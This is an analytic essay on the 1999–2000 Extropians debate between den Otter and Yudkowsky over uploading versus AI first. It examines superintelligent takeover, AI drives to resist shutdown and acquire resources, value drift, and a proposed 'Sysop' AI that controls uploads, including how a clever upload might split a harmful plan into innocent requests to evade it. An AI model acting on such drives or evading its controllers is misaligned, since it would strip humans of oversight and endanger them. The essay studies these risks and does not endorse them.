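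The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross found the whole debate disturbing and questioned two of its assumptions. The first was that uploading would work. If neurons did important computation in their internal skeletons, the usual estimates of the brain's computing power might be too low by a factor of ten billion to a trillion. With computing power doubling every two years, hardware would need another 66 to 80 years to make up the difference, which would delay uploading from 2040 into the next century. Stross claimed only that nobody could rule this out until they knew how the brain stored long-term memories. He added that an error of this size would mean that a superintelligence was less far above humans than people assumed. The error would still have hurt den Otter's plan more than Yudkowsky's, because an AI designer need not copy the brain's method.

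Stross also doubted that uploads would have a motive to harm anyone. He argued that there would be more than enough material for computers at first, and that converting the solar system into computers would take a long time. He expected that other people could upload, perhaps for many years, before anyone had to compete for resources, in which case there was little need for everyone to go at once. But den Otter worried more about the danger rivals posed than about the resources they would use, and he wrote the following March that the security problem would remain even if scarcity never became a problem. Stross's argument removes one reason for a quick attack but doesn't address that fear.

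### Would the first uploads survive?

Yudkowsky regarded the first uploads as "suicide volunteers", so he thought a sensible person would let others go first. If the first uploads were charitable, he argued, they could help the second wave through safely, and if they weren't, they would have no obvious reason to spare den Otter if he uploaded alongside them. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to respect humans about as much as humans respect ants, so he doubted that there would be a second wave.

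Den Otter relied on animal tests to make the procedure safe. He argued that if researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, they could probably upload a human. Yudkowsky called this a "big 'if'". Animal tests would have caught gross failures. An uploaded ape could show that it still knew its keepers and remembered its training, but it could not report that its memories felt wrong or that it no longer cared about the same things. Den Otter made a better suggestion, a reversible procedure that would leave the brain intact and let consciousness switch between brain and machine. A human volunteer could then come back and describe the experience. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was now assuming uploading kiosks at the local supermarket, a technology Yudkowsky dated to 2060.

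Testing the scan would not make the upgrades safe, and den Otter's method for testing upgrades had a drawback he did not discuss. He wanted the test copies to run slowly relative to the original. If a copy ran at a hundredth of the original's speed, a month of the copy's life would take more than eight years of the original's, and a member who skipped the tests could use those years to pull ahead. More careful testing by some members would therefore make it harder to keep the group together.

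Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being deleted. Den Otter had suggested that someone might "surgically" remove the copies' free will, but a copy altered this way would no longer reliably show how an upgrade would affect the original.

### Could the members stay equal?

Yudkowsky put the chance of keeping millions of uploads advancing at the same pace at zero, and den Otter partly agreed. Den Otter wrote that non-sentient AIs might keep them together up to a certain level, but "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". He thought a fighting chance was still better than surrender to an AI.

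In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that no such arrangement could last. Upgrading was "inherently runaway", because a more intelligent upload would be better at increasing its own intelligence. The first member able to rewrite her own source code would see that another might soon do the same, and would take control at once to protect herself, even if she had joined with the best intentions.

How much a small lead matters depends on how the upgrades accelerate. Suppose one upload starts a month after another and both double in speed every two years. The leader stays about 3% faster, which the group could probably tolerate. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in "Staring into the Singularity", the leader's speed becomes infinite after four years, when the other upload is only 32 times as fast as when it began. Physical limits would presumably prevent that, but the leader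 might still have complete power over the slower upload for the month it takes to catch up. Synchronized uploading is therefore plausible if intelligence grows steadily, but very fragile if each improvement speeds up the next as strongly as both men expected.

To solve the problem, den Otter proposed on 13 March 2000 that a "dumb" AI, in effect an elaborate computer program, should run the upload sequence. The uploads might go into separate, self-sufficient escape capsules that would carry them into space. If they quarrelled, they would have to fight in the physical world. Or they might all share one computer, where they could fight or merge in virtual reality. He admitted that a hive mind might not appeal to individualists, but thought it could prove a reasonable or even necessary compromise.

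Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a controller that was both useful and dumb. He thought an AI intelligent enough for the job would see that it ought to improve, and that by then somebody would have built a self-improving AI anyway. This objection goes too far, because the upload sequence itself would not need an intelligent controller. An ordinary operating system shares out processor time without understanding the programs it runs, and something similar could start a thousand uploads together and run them at equal speed. But it could not detect whether one of them had found a cleverer way to think. To keep the uploads equally intelligent, the controller would have to understand what they were doing to their own minds and be able to stop them.

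Den Otter reached much the same conclusion in the message of 13 March. As a compromise, he suggested that synthetic minds could bring all the uploads to about the same level, boosting some and slowing others, and then shut themselves down or merge with the uploads. He acknowledged that these minds might change before the shutdown and kill everyone. His original plan was meant to avoid depending on a superhuman AI, but this version depended on one to equalize the uploads, which was its most delicate step.

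The two men disagreed less about what might happen if the whole group did become Powers together. Den Otter hoped for a version of mutually assured destruction, in which no Power would attack because the others could retaliate. He later put the chance that uploads would survive at 10–70%. Yudkowsky gave a stable balance among equal Powers a 20–40% chance, provided that defence beat attack or that each Power could detect an attack in time to strike back. But he argued that somebody would gain the ability to strike first before the group could get from a basement laboratory to that balance.

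Den Otter's optimism about this balance is hard to reconcile with his other views. He had told Max More that, past a certain level of power, competition would do more harm than good, and he had told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would not stop until it controlled everything. Yet he expected a thousand superintelligences to compromise. He could reconcile these views by saying that a Power destroys the weak and bargains with its equals. But then the plan would work only if the superintelligences stayed equal, and he had already conceded that they wouldn't.

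### Rivals and outsiders

Yudkowsky next objected that den Otter had set himself conditions that his competitors could ignore. A reckless researcher would not wait until everyone could upload together, and an open AI project would be far ahead "while you're still dotting your 'i's and crossing your 't's". Den Otter answered that an easier course was not necessarily the right one. He also thought that the odds depended partly on people like Yudkowsky, because uploading might become the most likely path if some of the leading AI researchers switched to IA. A breakthrough in enhancing the brain might come within ten years, or AI might turn out harder than Yudkowsky supposed.

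Yudkowsky replied that his measure of success was "AI OR uploading". If den Otter's project worked, Yudkowsky would count it as a success for himself too, so he had no reason to obstruct it. Den Otter accepted only uploading, and only if it included him. Yudkowsky's broader goal gave him an advantage as a planner, since he could pursue whichever technology arrived first. But it did not show that the first to arrive would be safe, and den Otter had excluded AI because of concerns about safety.

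Yudkowsky's last objection was that a project whose members meant to become gods and crush everyone else "like bugs" would have trouble finding volunteers. Den Otter replied that anyone who joined would have an equal chance to upload, and that the plan was no secret, since it was all over the web. He added that people and organizations could also help without knowing what they were helping with. Yudkowsky compared the promise of an equal chance to offering every volunteer programmer a computer factory. The first places would be extremely expensive, as den Otter had said, and the project could not promise one to everyone whose help it needed.

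Den Otter's later messages made the recruiting problem worse. In March 2000 he wrote that government bans would not stop a dedicated group, and that all uploaded minds would erase the rest of humanity if that were the most logical course. He described his real rivals as a small financial and technological elite, and said most people would "never know what hit them". The list's archive was public, so anyone who read it could see that people outside the project had good reason to oppose it.

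### A 1% chance against a 10% chance

Yudkowsky tried several times to settle the argument with numbers. In March 1999 he reasoned that if hostile Powers left room for only one winner, a given person's chance of being that winner was one in six billion, and at most one in a hundred with every advantage. On 25 July he allowed for six winners, which raised the starting chance to one in a billion. He put den Otter's chance of a place at 1%, which he called "extremely optimistic", and the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, which he called "extremely pessimistic". He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI.

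Paul Hughes agreed with the figures for uploading, but he remained unconvinced until Yudkowsky said how likely he thought benevolence was, and why. Den Otter challenged the 1% figure. He argued that if the project had 6,000 places and half of all serious transhumanists took part, each of them would have a much better chance than that, because hardly anyone else was interested. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that had a nine in ten chance of killing him.

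The comparison is not persuasive because the two percentages measure different things. The 1% is one person's chance of getting a place among the first uploads, while the 10% is the chance of an outcome that would be good for everyone alive. If six people uploaded first and treated the rest of humanity well, almost everybody would survive, but by Yudkowsky's 1% measure the result would be a failure for all but those six. A fair comparison would be between the chance that the first uploads are benevolent and the chance that the first AI is.

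Yudkowsky could defend the comparison as an argument meant only for den Otter, who cared about his own survival and assumed that any Power other than himself would probably kill him. If uploading came first, his chance of getting a place among those uploaded was therefore a reasonable estimate of his chance of surviving. Read this way, the argument gives a selfish man a reason to prefer AI, but it doesn't show what would be best for humanity.

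Den Otter put the chance of survival under his plan at better than 10% for everyone, and at up to 50% for those who took part. He reasoned that if uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would probably compromise to avoid a lethal conflict. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, he thought humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. Yudkowsky thought the second outcome much more likely. He also objected that den Otter had compared only the results of uploading and AI, and had ignored that uploading would take so much longer that a war might well come first.

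In March 2000 Yudkowsky restated the choice with different numbers. He had just argued in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that a seed AI before 2015 was realistic but that uploading a thousand people together by then was not. He now asked readers to imagine two boxes, one giving a 30% chance of survival and the other 0.1%, and said that all that mattered was which number was larger. When den Otter asked where the numbers came from, Yudkowsky said that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% followed from symmetry, since if one person in a group of a thousand survives, each member has one chance in a thousand.

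Den Otter accepted Yudkowsky's arithmetic "if there can be only one", and the 0.1% figure depends heavily on that condition. If there is a 1% chance that all thousand members survive and a 99% chance that only one does, each member's chance of surviving is 1% plus 99% of 0.1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times Yudkowsky's figure. In the same month, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew enough to put the chance of giving an AI stable goals as low as 1%. By that standard, he did not know enough to be 99.9% sure that uploads would fight until one was left.

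### What the comparison should have included

A better comparison has to allow for uploading losing the race. Let *q* be the chance that uploading wins it, and *r* the chance of a good outcome if it does. Let *a* be the chance that AI is benevolent if people pursue it directly, and *s* the chance of a good outcome if they try for uploading first and fail. The upload-first plan is the better choice when

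*qr* + (1 − *q*)*s* > *a*.

When *r* is larger than *s*, *q* must therefore exceed (*a* − *s*)/(*r* − *s*). In the examples below, *s* is half of *a*, on the assumption that AI is more dangerous when careful people have spent their time on something else. The values of *s* and the combinations are only illustrative.

| *a*: AI pursued directly | *s*: uploading tried, but loses | *r*: uploading wins | *q* needed for upload-first |
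|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | more than about 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | more than about 33% |
| 30% | 15% | 50% | more than about 43% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | no value is enough |

The first row combines Yudkowsky's pessimistic figure for AI with den Otter's most hopeful figure for participants. With those figures, uploading needs only about a one-in-nine chance of winning the race to match the AI plan. The last row uses the 50% that Yudkowsky actually gave for benevolent AI. With that figure, uploading would only match the AI plan even if it were certain to win the race.

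The second row is closer to the position of an outsider, whose chance of survival den Otter claimed only was better than 10%. With *r* at 20%, uploading has to be three times as likely to win before an outsider should support it. A participant and an outsider could agree about every technology and still disagree about the plan. If *r* was 10% or less, no outsider who accepted Yudkowsky's pessimistic figure for AI should have supported the plan.

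The answer is also very sensitive to *a*, and Yudkowsky's estimate of it kept changing. On 1 August 1999 he wrote that it was 30% on some days, 10% on others and 70% on others, so he split the difference and called it a coin flip. He added that AI was still humanity's best chance even on the 10% days. That follows only if uploading was very unlikely to win the race or very unlikely to end well, and he believed both.

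His own figures also suggest that 50% was too high a value for *a*. In the same message he said his chance of success was dropping into the thirties because he expected nanotechnology five years before AI. If he meant only the chance of finishing in time, a 35% chance of finishing and a 50% chance of benevolence multiply to roughly 17%. With *s* again at half of *a* and *r* at 50%, uploading would need about a 21% chance of winning. But uploading also had to beat nanotechnology, and his dates put it 25 years behind.

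## Would an uploaded human be safer than a designed mind?

Whether uploading should have come first depends partly on what kind of superintelligence an uploaded person would become. Yudkowsky thought an upload would probably be more dangerous than a well-designed AI. Den Otter feared that either could be deadly to everyone else, so he wanted to be among the superintelligences himself. Neither relied much on the argument that a copied human would start out with human values, which now seems the obvious case for uploads. Other people developed that argument later.

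### Source code and untidy minds

In March 1999, an Extropians thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" turned to who could be trusted with superhuman power. Den Otter said he trusted nobody. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted Elisson, the AI in his design document "Coding a Transhuman AI". If he had to safeguard his own interests, or had promised to safeguard someone else's, he "wouldn't trust *any* mind unless I could see the source code". He claimed to understand both human motives and Elisson's, and said this was why he preferred Elisson even to himself. He thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because he did not understand its architecture.

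Elisson existed only on paper, though. It had never had the opportunity to betray anyone, as people have long done to one another, and the only evidence of its reliability was its designer's description.

On 28 July 1999 Yudkowsky explained why he thought human minds were too messy to survive structural changes. Evolution never had to make brains easy to alter, whereas a programmer can plan for alteration from the start. To give an invented example, an upload who enlarged her memory might no longer be able to let go of old grievances, because forgetting had always helped her get over them. Yudkowsky therefore thought that "destructive insanity" was far more likely in an upgraded human than in a clean design. He said that even from a strictly selfish standpoint, "I'd rather trust an AI than *me*."

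He thought there was zero chance that a superintelligence would preserve whatever people hoped to keep, whether it began as an upload or an AI, and called the AI's chance only "a more plausible zero".

Den Otter objected that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, so he had no reason to trust it more than he trusted its programmers, let alone himself. Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether evolution was more trustworthy than a human designer, especially for producing an upgradable mind, which evolution had never selected for. He said he would believe den Otter could out-upgrade a seed AI when den Otter could outswim a nuclear submarine. This is a good answer about which mind would be easier to improve, but that mind could still have the wrong goals, and it would then become dangerous sooner.

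The argument about source code also depends on the assumption that someone who can read a mind's code can understand the mind. An upload would be a computer file too, and researchers could inspect every simulated neuron in it, but they would have no explanation of how the neurons produce motives. The AI systems of the 2020s present the same difficulty, because a neural network's tendencies are stored in billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet derive a reliable list of goals from them. By the standard Yudkowsky set in March 1999, he should trust neither these systems nor an upload.

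Yudkowsky was less strict about particular people. If a large organization were the first to upload someone, he expected it to choose a person like Lee Daniel Crocker, a subscriber he described as altruistic and respectful of other people's goals. When Crocker joked about being on the list of sane people, Yudkowsky said he would not bar either of them from uploading, because neither would do anything irrevocable before becoming intelligent enough to reach the same truth from any starting point.

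In the same message he asked which was the greater danger, that a mature Power might still depend on what it had started as, or that some "first-stage transhuman" might run amok. He was more worried about the second. That is the better reason for his distrust of uploads, because it requires no theory about the final goals of superintelligences. A person who went mad halfway through her upgrades could do enormous harm, whatever she might have come to believe later. But an AI with a programming error could do the same, so the argument favors AI only if the design is as clean as Yudkowsky expected.

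### Why den Otter trusted neither

Den Otter claimed that uploading a large group would give everyone a better chance of survival than building an AI. But in March 2000 he wrote that he would distrust AIs no more than uploaded humans. A year earlier Yudkowsky had asked whether he was so sure that AI Powers would kill him, and that human Powers would be his friends, that he would deliberately avoid an AI-based Singularity. Den Otter answered that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat. He preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of others. He favored synchronized uploading because it would let him become a Power without having to trust whoever became one first.

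He based this on the theory that evolution gave humans altruism, bonding and honor because individuals are weak and have to cooperate. A superintelligence would not be weak and could rewrite its own mind, so it would discard any of these traits it had. It would then deal with humans, because they might create competitors.

Max More had read only part of the thread when he objected on 28 July that this treated the world as zero-sum. By the same reasoning, he argued, adults should keep children ignorant and rich countries should fear Africa's development. He thought that even very powerful beings would benefit from exchange, and that uploaded humans would be more people to trade with. But he agreed with den Otter that some superintelligences might want to destroy humanity and that it made sense to face them from a position of strength. He also preferred IA to independent AI, because he wanted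 to become something better rather than step aside for it.

Den Otter replied that a superintelligence could get everything it needed from itself. It could overcome obstacles by building more computing modules or trying new ways of thinking, and it could create company if it wanted any. The value of peers would therefore fall to zero and then become negative, because peers use resources and might have hostile goals.

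More's examples involve people of broadly similar abilities who are hard to replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a human alive takes 100 units of energy a day, and that a machine can do her day's work for one unit. A superintelligence that controlled the energy would lose 99 units a day by keeping her. If humans owned their energy and could defend it, they could go on trading, but den Otter doubted that they could defend anything against a superintelligence. More was right that power does not always make cooperation pointless, but he did not show that cooperation would protect people who had nothing a superintelligence needed.

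Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter that a superintelligence would not need peers or feel lonely, but disagreed about what would be left once it had discarded the emotions that evolution gave humans. Den Otter thought that self-preservation would remain. In September 1999 Yudkowsky mocked this with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? The last letter of *abc* moves one step forward in the alphabet, but nothing follows *z*. Yudkowsky thought the best answer was *wyz*, which mirrors the change by moving the first letter one step back. The answer *dyz* just puts a *d* where it makes no sense. He said den Otter had seen that evolved emotions were arbitrary, then picked one and declared it sacred.

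### Is altruism the default?

Yudkowsky answered that altruism would remain. He wrote in July 1999, "Altruism is the default state of intelligence", and argued that selfishness was the more complex emotion, which "takes *work*". Den Otter replied that existence takes work too, and that this did not make it irrational.

Much of the disagreement came from the word "altruism". Yudkowsky used it to mean doing what is right and acting on the truth, and said explicitly that he did not mean working for the benefit of others. Den Otter called Yudkowsky's meaning common sense and suggested that he find another term for it. A mind that was altruistic in Yudkowsky's sense might conclude that killing everyone was right, so he could call altruism the default and still put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%.

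Yudkowsky was prepared to accept the unfavorable case. In a March 1999 message he imagined that Powers might keep humanity alive only because exterminating it would scare other species away from their own Singularities. In that case, he wrote, he would kill himself to free his share of the resources, unless even that might scare them. This kind of altruism offered little comfort to anyone who, like den Otter, asked whether AI would be safe.

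Yudkowsky supported the claim with an argument about a reasoner that starts with no goals. In February 1999 he had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a formal goal system would find its own goals, whatever it started with, and that he had derived this formally. By March he had separated the design from any belief in objective morality. The AI needed only to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and he thought this was enough for it to choose.

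But the assumption does not identify the best option. Suppose a mind has to choose between two buttons and knows only that one is better. It has no more reason to press one than the other, but it does have a reason to find out more first, and therefore to stay in existence, acquire better instruments and stop anyone from interfering. The blank-slate argument may explain why such a mind would act at all, but the actions that follow from it look much like those den Otter feared.

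Yudkowsky also appealed to Occam's Razor, the principle that one should not assume more than necessary. He thought selfishness required an extra assumption because it singled out one individual. In his notation, a selfish agent tries to increase the power of "me", whereas a rational one tries to increase the power of any entity that shares its goal. But Occam's Razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and a simple goal is no more likely to be right than a complicated one. Caring for humans would also fail the test, since it too favors particular beings. It would arguably need a longer description than selfishness, because a programmer would have to specify what humans are and what is good for them.

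Yudkowsky's 50% figure came partly from the argument about altruism and partly from his inability to reconcile either hostile or helpful Powers with what astronomers saw. If Powers were hungry for resources, the first one in the universe should already have consumed the Earth. If they wanted to encourage Singularities, they should have sent robots to help. Den Otter suggested that humans might be first, which Yudkowsky considered 95% unlikely. The figure therefore reflects his ignorance and is not evidence that half of all possible AIs would be benevolent.

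Later theory supports neither man's idea of the default. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could care about human welfare, its own pleasure or something no human would think worth wanting. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely each of them is. But if it is correct, an AI will not become altruistic merely by becoming intelligent. Yudkowsky himself had dropped the opposite claim by the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, which treats benevolence as something to design.

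Den Otter's argument about survival has held up better, after some corrections. He first wrote that survival was a prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky formalized this as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G" and gave the counterexample of someone who wants to maximize human pleasure and might sensibly die in a raid on the headquarters of a group opposed to pleasure. Yudkowsky accused den Otter of turning survival from a means to most goals into a means to all of them, then into an end in itself, and finally into the only rational end.

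On 5 August den Otter conceded some of this. He now said that the real goal was pleasure, and that survival was the safest way to get more of it. All ultimate goals were arbitrary, he argued, but staying alive left time to find a better one. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, by his own account, had once been sure that the Powers would be nice and had since given up that belief. Yudkowsky could change his mind just as radically again, den Otter argued, but if a superintelligence had killed everyone, he would have no chance to correct the mistake.

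In 2000, Yudkowsky answered that a bias toward oneself is a product of natural selection, so an AI that had not evolved would have no point of view to favor. Den Otter replied that a mind with no goals would do nothing, and a mind with goals would have to stay alive to achieve them. He expected such a mind to treat other intelligent beings as threats to its control.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, makes a more careful version of den Otter's case. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their makers explicitly counteract them. Even without emotions or any special regard for itself, an AI that only wanted to prove theorems would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off and to turn more matter into computers. If Omohundro is right, den Otter was wrong to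 expect selfishness as an ultimate goal, but an AI without that goal might still treat people who stood in its way much as a selfish one would.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is still sound. An AI might willingly shut down if a better successor would pursue the same goal, but that would not help anyone the goal left out.

### The convergence dilemma

Yudkowsky had another argument, which did not require him to know whether superintelligences would be kind. He used it several times between March 1999 and March 2000, and it challenged den Otter's reason for preferring uploads. It can be stated as follows.

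1. As minds become superintelligent, either they all arrive at the same ultimate goals or they do not.
2. If they do, a Power that began as den Otter will want the same things as a Power that began as a program.
3. If they do not, some of den Otter's motives might survive his transformation. Engineers could then use whatever preserved them to build an AI that stayed benevolent.
4. In neither case does anyone gain by waiting for uploads. Since AI can come sooner, and delay risks a nanotechnological war, AI should come first.

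The second premise appears in July 1999, when Yudkowsky asked what difference it made whether the program that became a Power had the label "den Otter" or "Bill Gates", if both would end up in exactly the same state. His bluntest statement of the third came in September, when he wrote that if an uploaded Otter managed to keep any of his motivations, selfish or otherwise, "you could use the same pattern to create a reliably benevolent Power". In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* he combined the two premises and added that anything true of every advanced mind would hold for "both humanborn and synthetic Minds", his terms for uploads and AIs.

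Den Otter replied to the point with a single word, "True".

He did answer the second premise. Even if both programs reached the same state, he said, his consciousness demanded continuity, and he wanted to feel the glory of ascension personally. If someone else reached the same goals after he died, that would be of no use to him. Although this is a coherent reason for wanting to go first, it gives other people no reason to let him.

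Yudkowsky argued in January 2000 that if becoming a Power could erase den Otter's concern for others, it was just as likely to erase his concern for himself. An Otter-Power might overwrite itself with some optimized mechanism and not care whether anything of den Otter remained. Den Otter thought the two were not equally likely, because altruism had evolved only to help creatures survive and was therefore "the auxiliary of an auxiliary". But the argument that Powers will protect themselves does not answer Yudkowsky's objection. A Power needs to preserve its goals and its ability to act on them, but it doesn't need den Otter's memories or personality and could delete them to make room for something more useful.

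The third premise is the weakest. If human motives can survive an upgrade, a benevolent superintelligence is possible, but that does not mean anyone knows how to write one. An uploader copies a person's motives along with everything else and need not understand them, whereas an AI designer has to find the pattern and put it into a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky admitted that this might be "nontrivial", and much of the case for uploads depends on how difficult it is.

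The first premise also leaves out the possibility that Powers with different ultimate goals might all conclude that they should seize resources and remove rivals. In that case, an upload's original values would matter a great deal to her and to anyone she loved, but they might not protect strangers.

| As minds become superintelligent | What follows for the choice |
|---|---|
| All adopt the same goals, which are good for humans | The faster route is better |
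| All adopt the same goals, which are bad for humans | Neither route is safe, and going first helps den Otter only if the Power is still him |
| Original goals last, and engineers can give an AI good ones | AI is better if it comes sooner |
| Original goals last, but engineers cannot yet give an AI good ones | A well-chosen upload is safer, if her values survive the upgrades |

Yudkowsky needed one of the first three rows to be true, or the last row to be true and upgrades to drive uploads mad. Den Otter needed both his goals and his self to last, and he needed a place among the first uploads. Neither man paid much attention to the last row, which offers the most to people who would never be among the first uploads.

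### Can uploads become smarter and keep their values?

By the early 2010s, people who worried about AI were debating that last row directly. Supporters of uploads pointed out that an emulation must reproduce a human brain fairly closely to work at all, so it should start with roughly human motives. An AI program, by contrast, can be highly capable and still have goals that nobody intended. Its designers may also be tempted to neglect safety to finish first. Uploaders would be less tempted to do so, since a hurried emulation might amount to a person with brain damage.

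Psychologists know much more about how people behave than about how a mind that nobody has built would behave. Supporters of uploads also used Yudkowsky's complaint about untidy minds as an argument for their own side. If the brain is messy and hard to improve, an upload would probably take longer than a cleanly designed AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, which would give other people more time to notice that something was wrong.

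Critics answered that people with power often abuse it, and that an accurate copy of a cruel person would be cruel. Selection might exclude the worst candidates, as Lorrey had hoped in 1999, but no one has ever tested how a person behaves with superhuman abilities. An inaccurate copy might be worse, if an error damaged the person's conscience but left their intelligence intact. An AI indifferent to people might kill them, but an upload could also want revenge.

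The more difficult objection concerns what happens after the copying. People could leave uploads as they are, fast but no wiser, or try to make them more intelligent.

Nobody knows exactly how the brain represents a person's values, so nobody could check that an improvement to an upload's mind had left her values unchanged. The upload could not reliably check this herself, because she would be using the altered mind to judge the change.

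Small changes could therefore add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each upgrade has a 99% chance of preserving an upload's values, and that the risks are independent. After 10 upgrades, the chance that her values are intact is about 90%. After 69 it falls just below 50%, the figure Yudkowsky gave for benevolent AI, and after 100 it is about 37%. An upload who had come to care a little less about other people would plan her next upgrade according to her new values and would see no reason to restore the old ones.

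Supporters replied that people's values have always changed, over a lifetime and over centuries, and that most people do not regard every change as a loss. Someone who thinks longer and knows more may come closer to what she wanted all along. A large and varied group of uploads could also watch for members who were going wrong. These are reasons to think the danger is smaller, but they do not rule it out. A group can correct one member's mistake only if the others have not made it too, and if everybody adopts the same attractive upgrade, they may all drift in the same direction. There is also no agreed way to tell moral progress from drift, since each generation of uploads would probably approve of its own values.

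It might be safer not to upgrade uploads at all. Uploads who only ran faster would avoid the architectural changes that Yudkowsky feared, and they could spend centuries of their own time working out how to improve a mind safely. But experience might still change them, since an upload running at a hundred times human speed would live through a century in a year, perhaps with very little company. If they were no more careful than other people, they might also use the extra time to build a dangerous AI, which could leave everyone else less time to prepare.

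A designed AI would also have to survive its own upgrades. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and express them as explicit utility functions, rules that score every outcome by how well it meets the system's goals. A system with such a rule can check each new version against it, and has good reason to, because a successor with different goals would not pursue the present ones. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that a clean design could survive changes that would derange a human.

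Stability also makes errors in the original goals harder to correct. An upload may drift away from good values, but an AI with slightly wrong values may preserve them perfectly and resist anyone who tries to change them. The stability Yudkowsky saw as an advantage is useful only if the designers get the goals right before the AI is powerful enough to defend them.

The AI systems of the 2020s do not fit either side's picture of a designed mind. They learn from human writing, so they begin with a detailed knowledge of what people value and how people reason, and in that respect they are less alien than the AI that upload supporters feared. But a system can describe kindness accurately without being kind, and its developers did not copy the brain processes that make people care about one another. These systems also lack the explicit, readable goals that were supposed to make Elisson more trustworthy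 than its author.

Nobody has yet uploaded a person, so the claim that a working emulation would keep the original person's motives is untested. If the claim is correct, the upload would be most trustworthy before its first upgrade, but it would also be least able to stop someone else's AI at that point.

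## Could an AI built first give people safe uploading afterwards?

An upload who could not defend herself against someone else's AI would be safer if a benevolent AI already protected her. Yudkowsky offered den Otter such an arrangement on 12 March 2000, in the message that opened the Extropians thread "Otter vs. Yudkowsky". He wanted den Otter to stop trying to become the first superintelligence and to support the creation of a Sysop that would upload him.

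### The offer

"Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. The Sysop's instructions would include letting den Otter upload and upgrade himself, and preventing him from harming anyone. Both men believed that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey, so Yudkowsky did not rely on built-in restraints. He reasoned that if superintelligences did not all end up with the same goals, an AI could keep its original ones and pursue them "for lack of anything better to do". He called this momentum. The Sysop would keep protecting people because it had found no reason to do anything else, just as an object in empty space keeps moving because nothing slows it down.

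A superintelligent upload could be dangerous, so the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than any upload. It would also need either far stronger physical defences or control over the uploads' access to the outside world, and Yudkowsky expected the latter. An upload who wanted to move some matter would send a request through the Sysop's application programming interface (API), the set of requests it accepts from other programs. The Sysop would carry out the request unless doing so would harm somebody. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave the example of a man who could do anything with the matter he controlled until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, at which point he would get an "illegal operation" error.

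Yudkowsky thought this arrangement would feel less constricting than it sounded, because an upload could pursue any goal that did not conflict with the Sysop's as easily as if she were the Sysop herself. In a later "Standing Challenge", which Jim Fehlinger, another subscriber, quoted in March 2001, he asked people to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. Full control over one's own nanobots did not count unless the person said what she would do with them. The challenge was a good argument that the rules need not forbid much, but it excluded den Otter's complaint in advance, because den Otter had no particular forbidden act in mind and simply did not want to depend on anyone's permission.

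Fehlinger pointed out that the Sysop would presumably have to out-think any group of its clients, in case they conspired against it, which seems to limit how far it could let them upgrade. Yudkowsky had suggested a way around this on 18 March 2000. Java programs ran inside a protective layer of software, which people could break because its human designers made mistakes. He thought that even a small Power should be able to design a layer that a big Power could not break. If he was right, the Sysop could contain people without limiting their upgrades. But it would still have to judge the purpose of their requests, and an upload cleverer than the Sysop might divide a harmful plan into requests that each looked innocent.

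The offer dealt with two of the obstacles to den Otter's own plan. Yudkowsky thought a faithful upload needed a smarter mind, which a Sysop would be, and its protection would mean that people didn't all have to upload at the same moment. He also thought a Sysop was a realistic possibility before 2015, unlike the simultaneous upload of a thousand people. He concluded that den Otter's most rational choice, whatever his goals, was to support a Sysop.

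The argument depends more on the AI coming first than on the exact year. But Yudkowsky's date covered both building a self-improving AI and giving it instructions that would last, and he did not separately estimate how long the second would take.

### A small share or the whole prize

On 18 March Yudkowsky compared the two plans as gambles for a selfish person. He estimated that AI had a 10–70% chance of giving den Otter 10<sup>47</sup> particles to compute with, roughly one person's share of the Solar System. He put the chance of getting 10<sup>56</sup> particles through uploading at between 0.0000001% and 0.1%.

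If each additional particle is worth as much as the last, uploading is the better choice on these figures. Even its lowest chance, multiplied by its prize, gives an average of 10<sup>47</sup> particles, while the most optimistic figure for AI gives 7 × 10<sup>46</sup>. The comparison supports the Sysop only if extra matter is worth less and less to someone who already has a lot. Yudkowsky had argued on 13 March that it is, because nobody could have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass.

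Den Otter answered that only a superintelligence could know that. But when Yudkowsky asked whether he would prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System or a one-in-six-billion chance of getting it all, den Otter chose the guaranteed share, though he called those odds unrealistically bad. He evidently did not value matter in proportion to its quantity, so Yudkowsky was right that a modest share could be the better choice. The remaining question was whether the Sysop would provide it.

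### Who monitors the Sysop?

Den Otter replied on 13 March that the arrangement was "certainly better than nothing". But he said the Sysop might decide at any time that it had better things to do than look after him, and could then alter or destroy him. He also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" Since humans would have designed the original AI, he argued, it might contain flaws that eventually made it murderous, and the uploads would be too restricted to stop it.

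Yudkowsky answered that he had considered letting the programmers override the Sysop, but he thought the public anxiety this would cause outweighed the danger of having no override. The programmers would therefore have to get the design right the first time, by which he meant that it had to tolerate flaws rather than be free of them.

Public anxiety is a poor reason to leave out a safety device. There are better reasons in Yudkowsky's other views. By his own account, an override could not force a superintelligence to obey. If it did work, the people who held it would have power over everyone the Sysop controlled. These are good reasons not to rely on an override, but they do not answer den Otter's question, because there would still be no one monitoring the Sysop.

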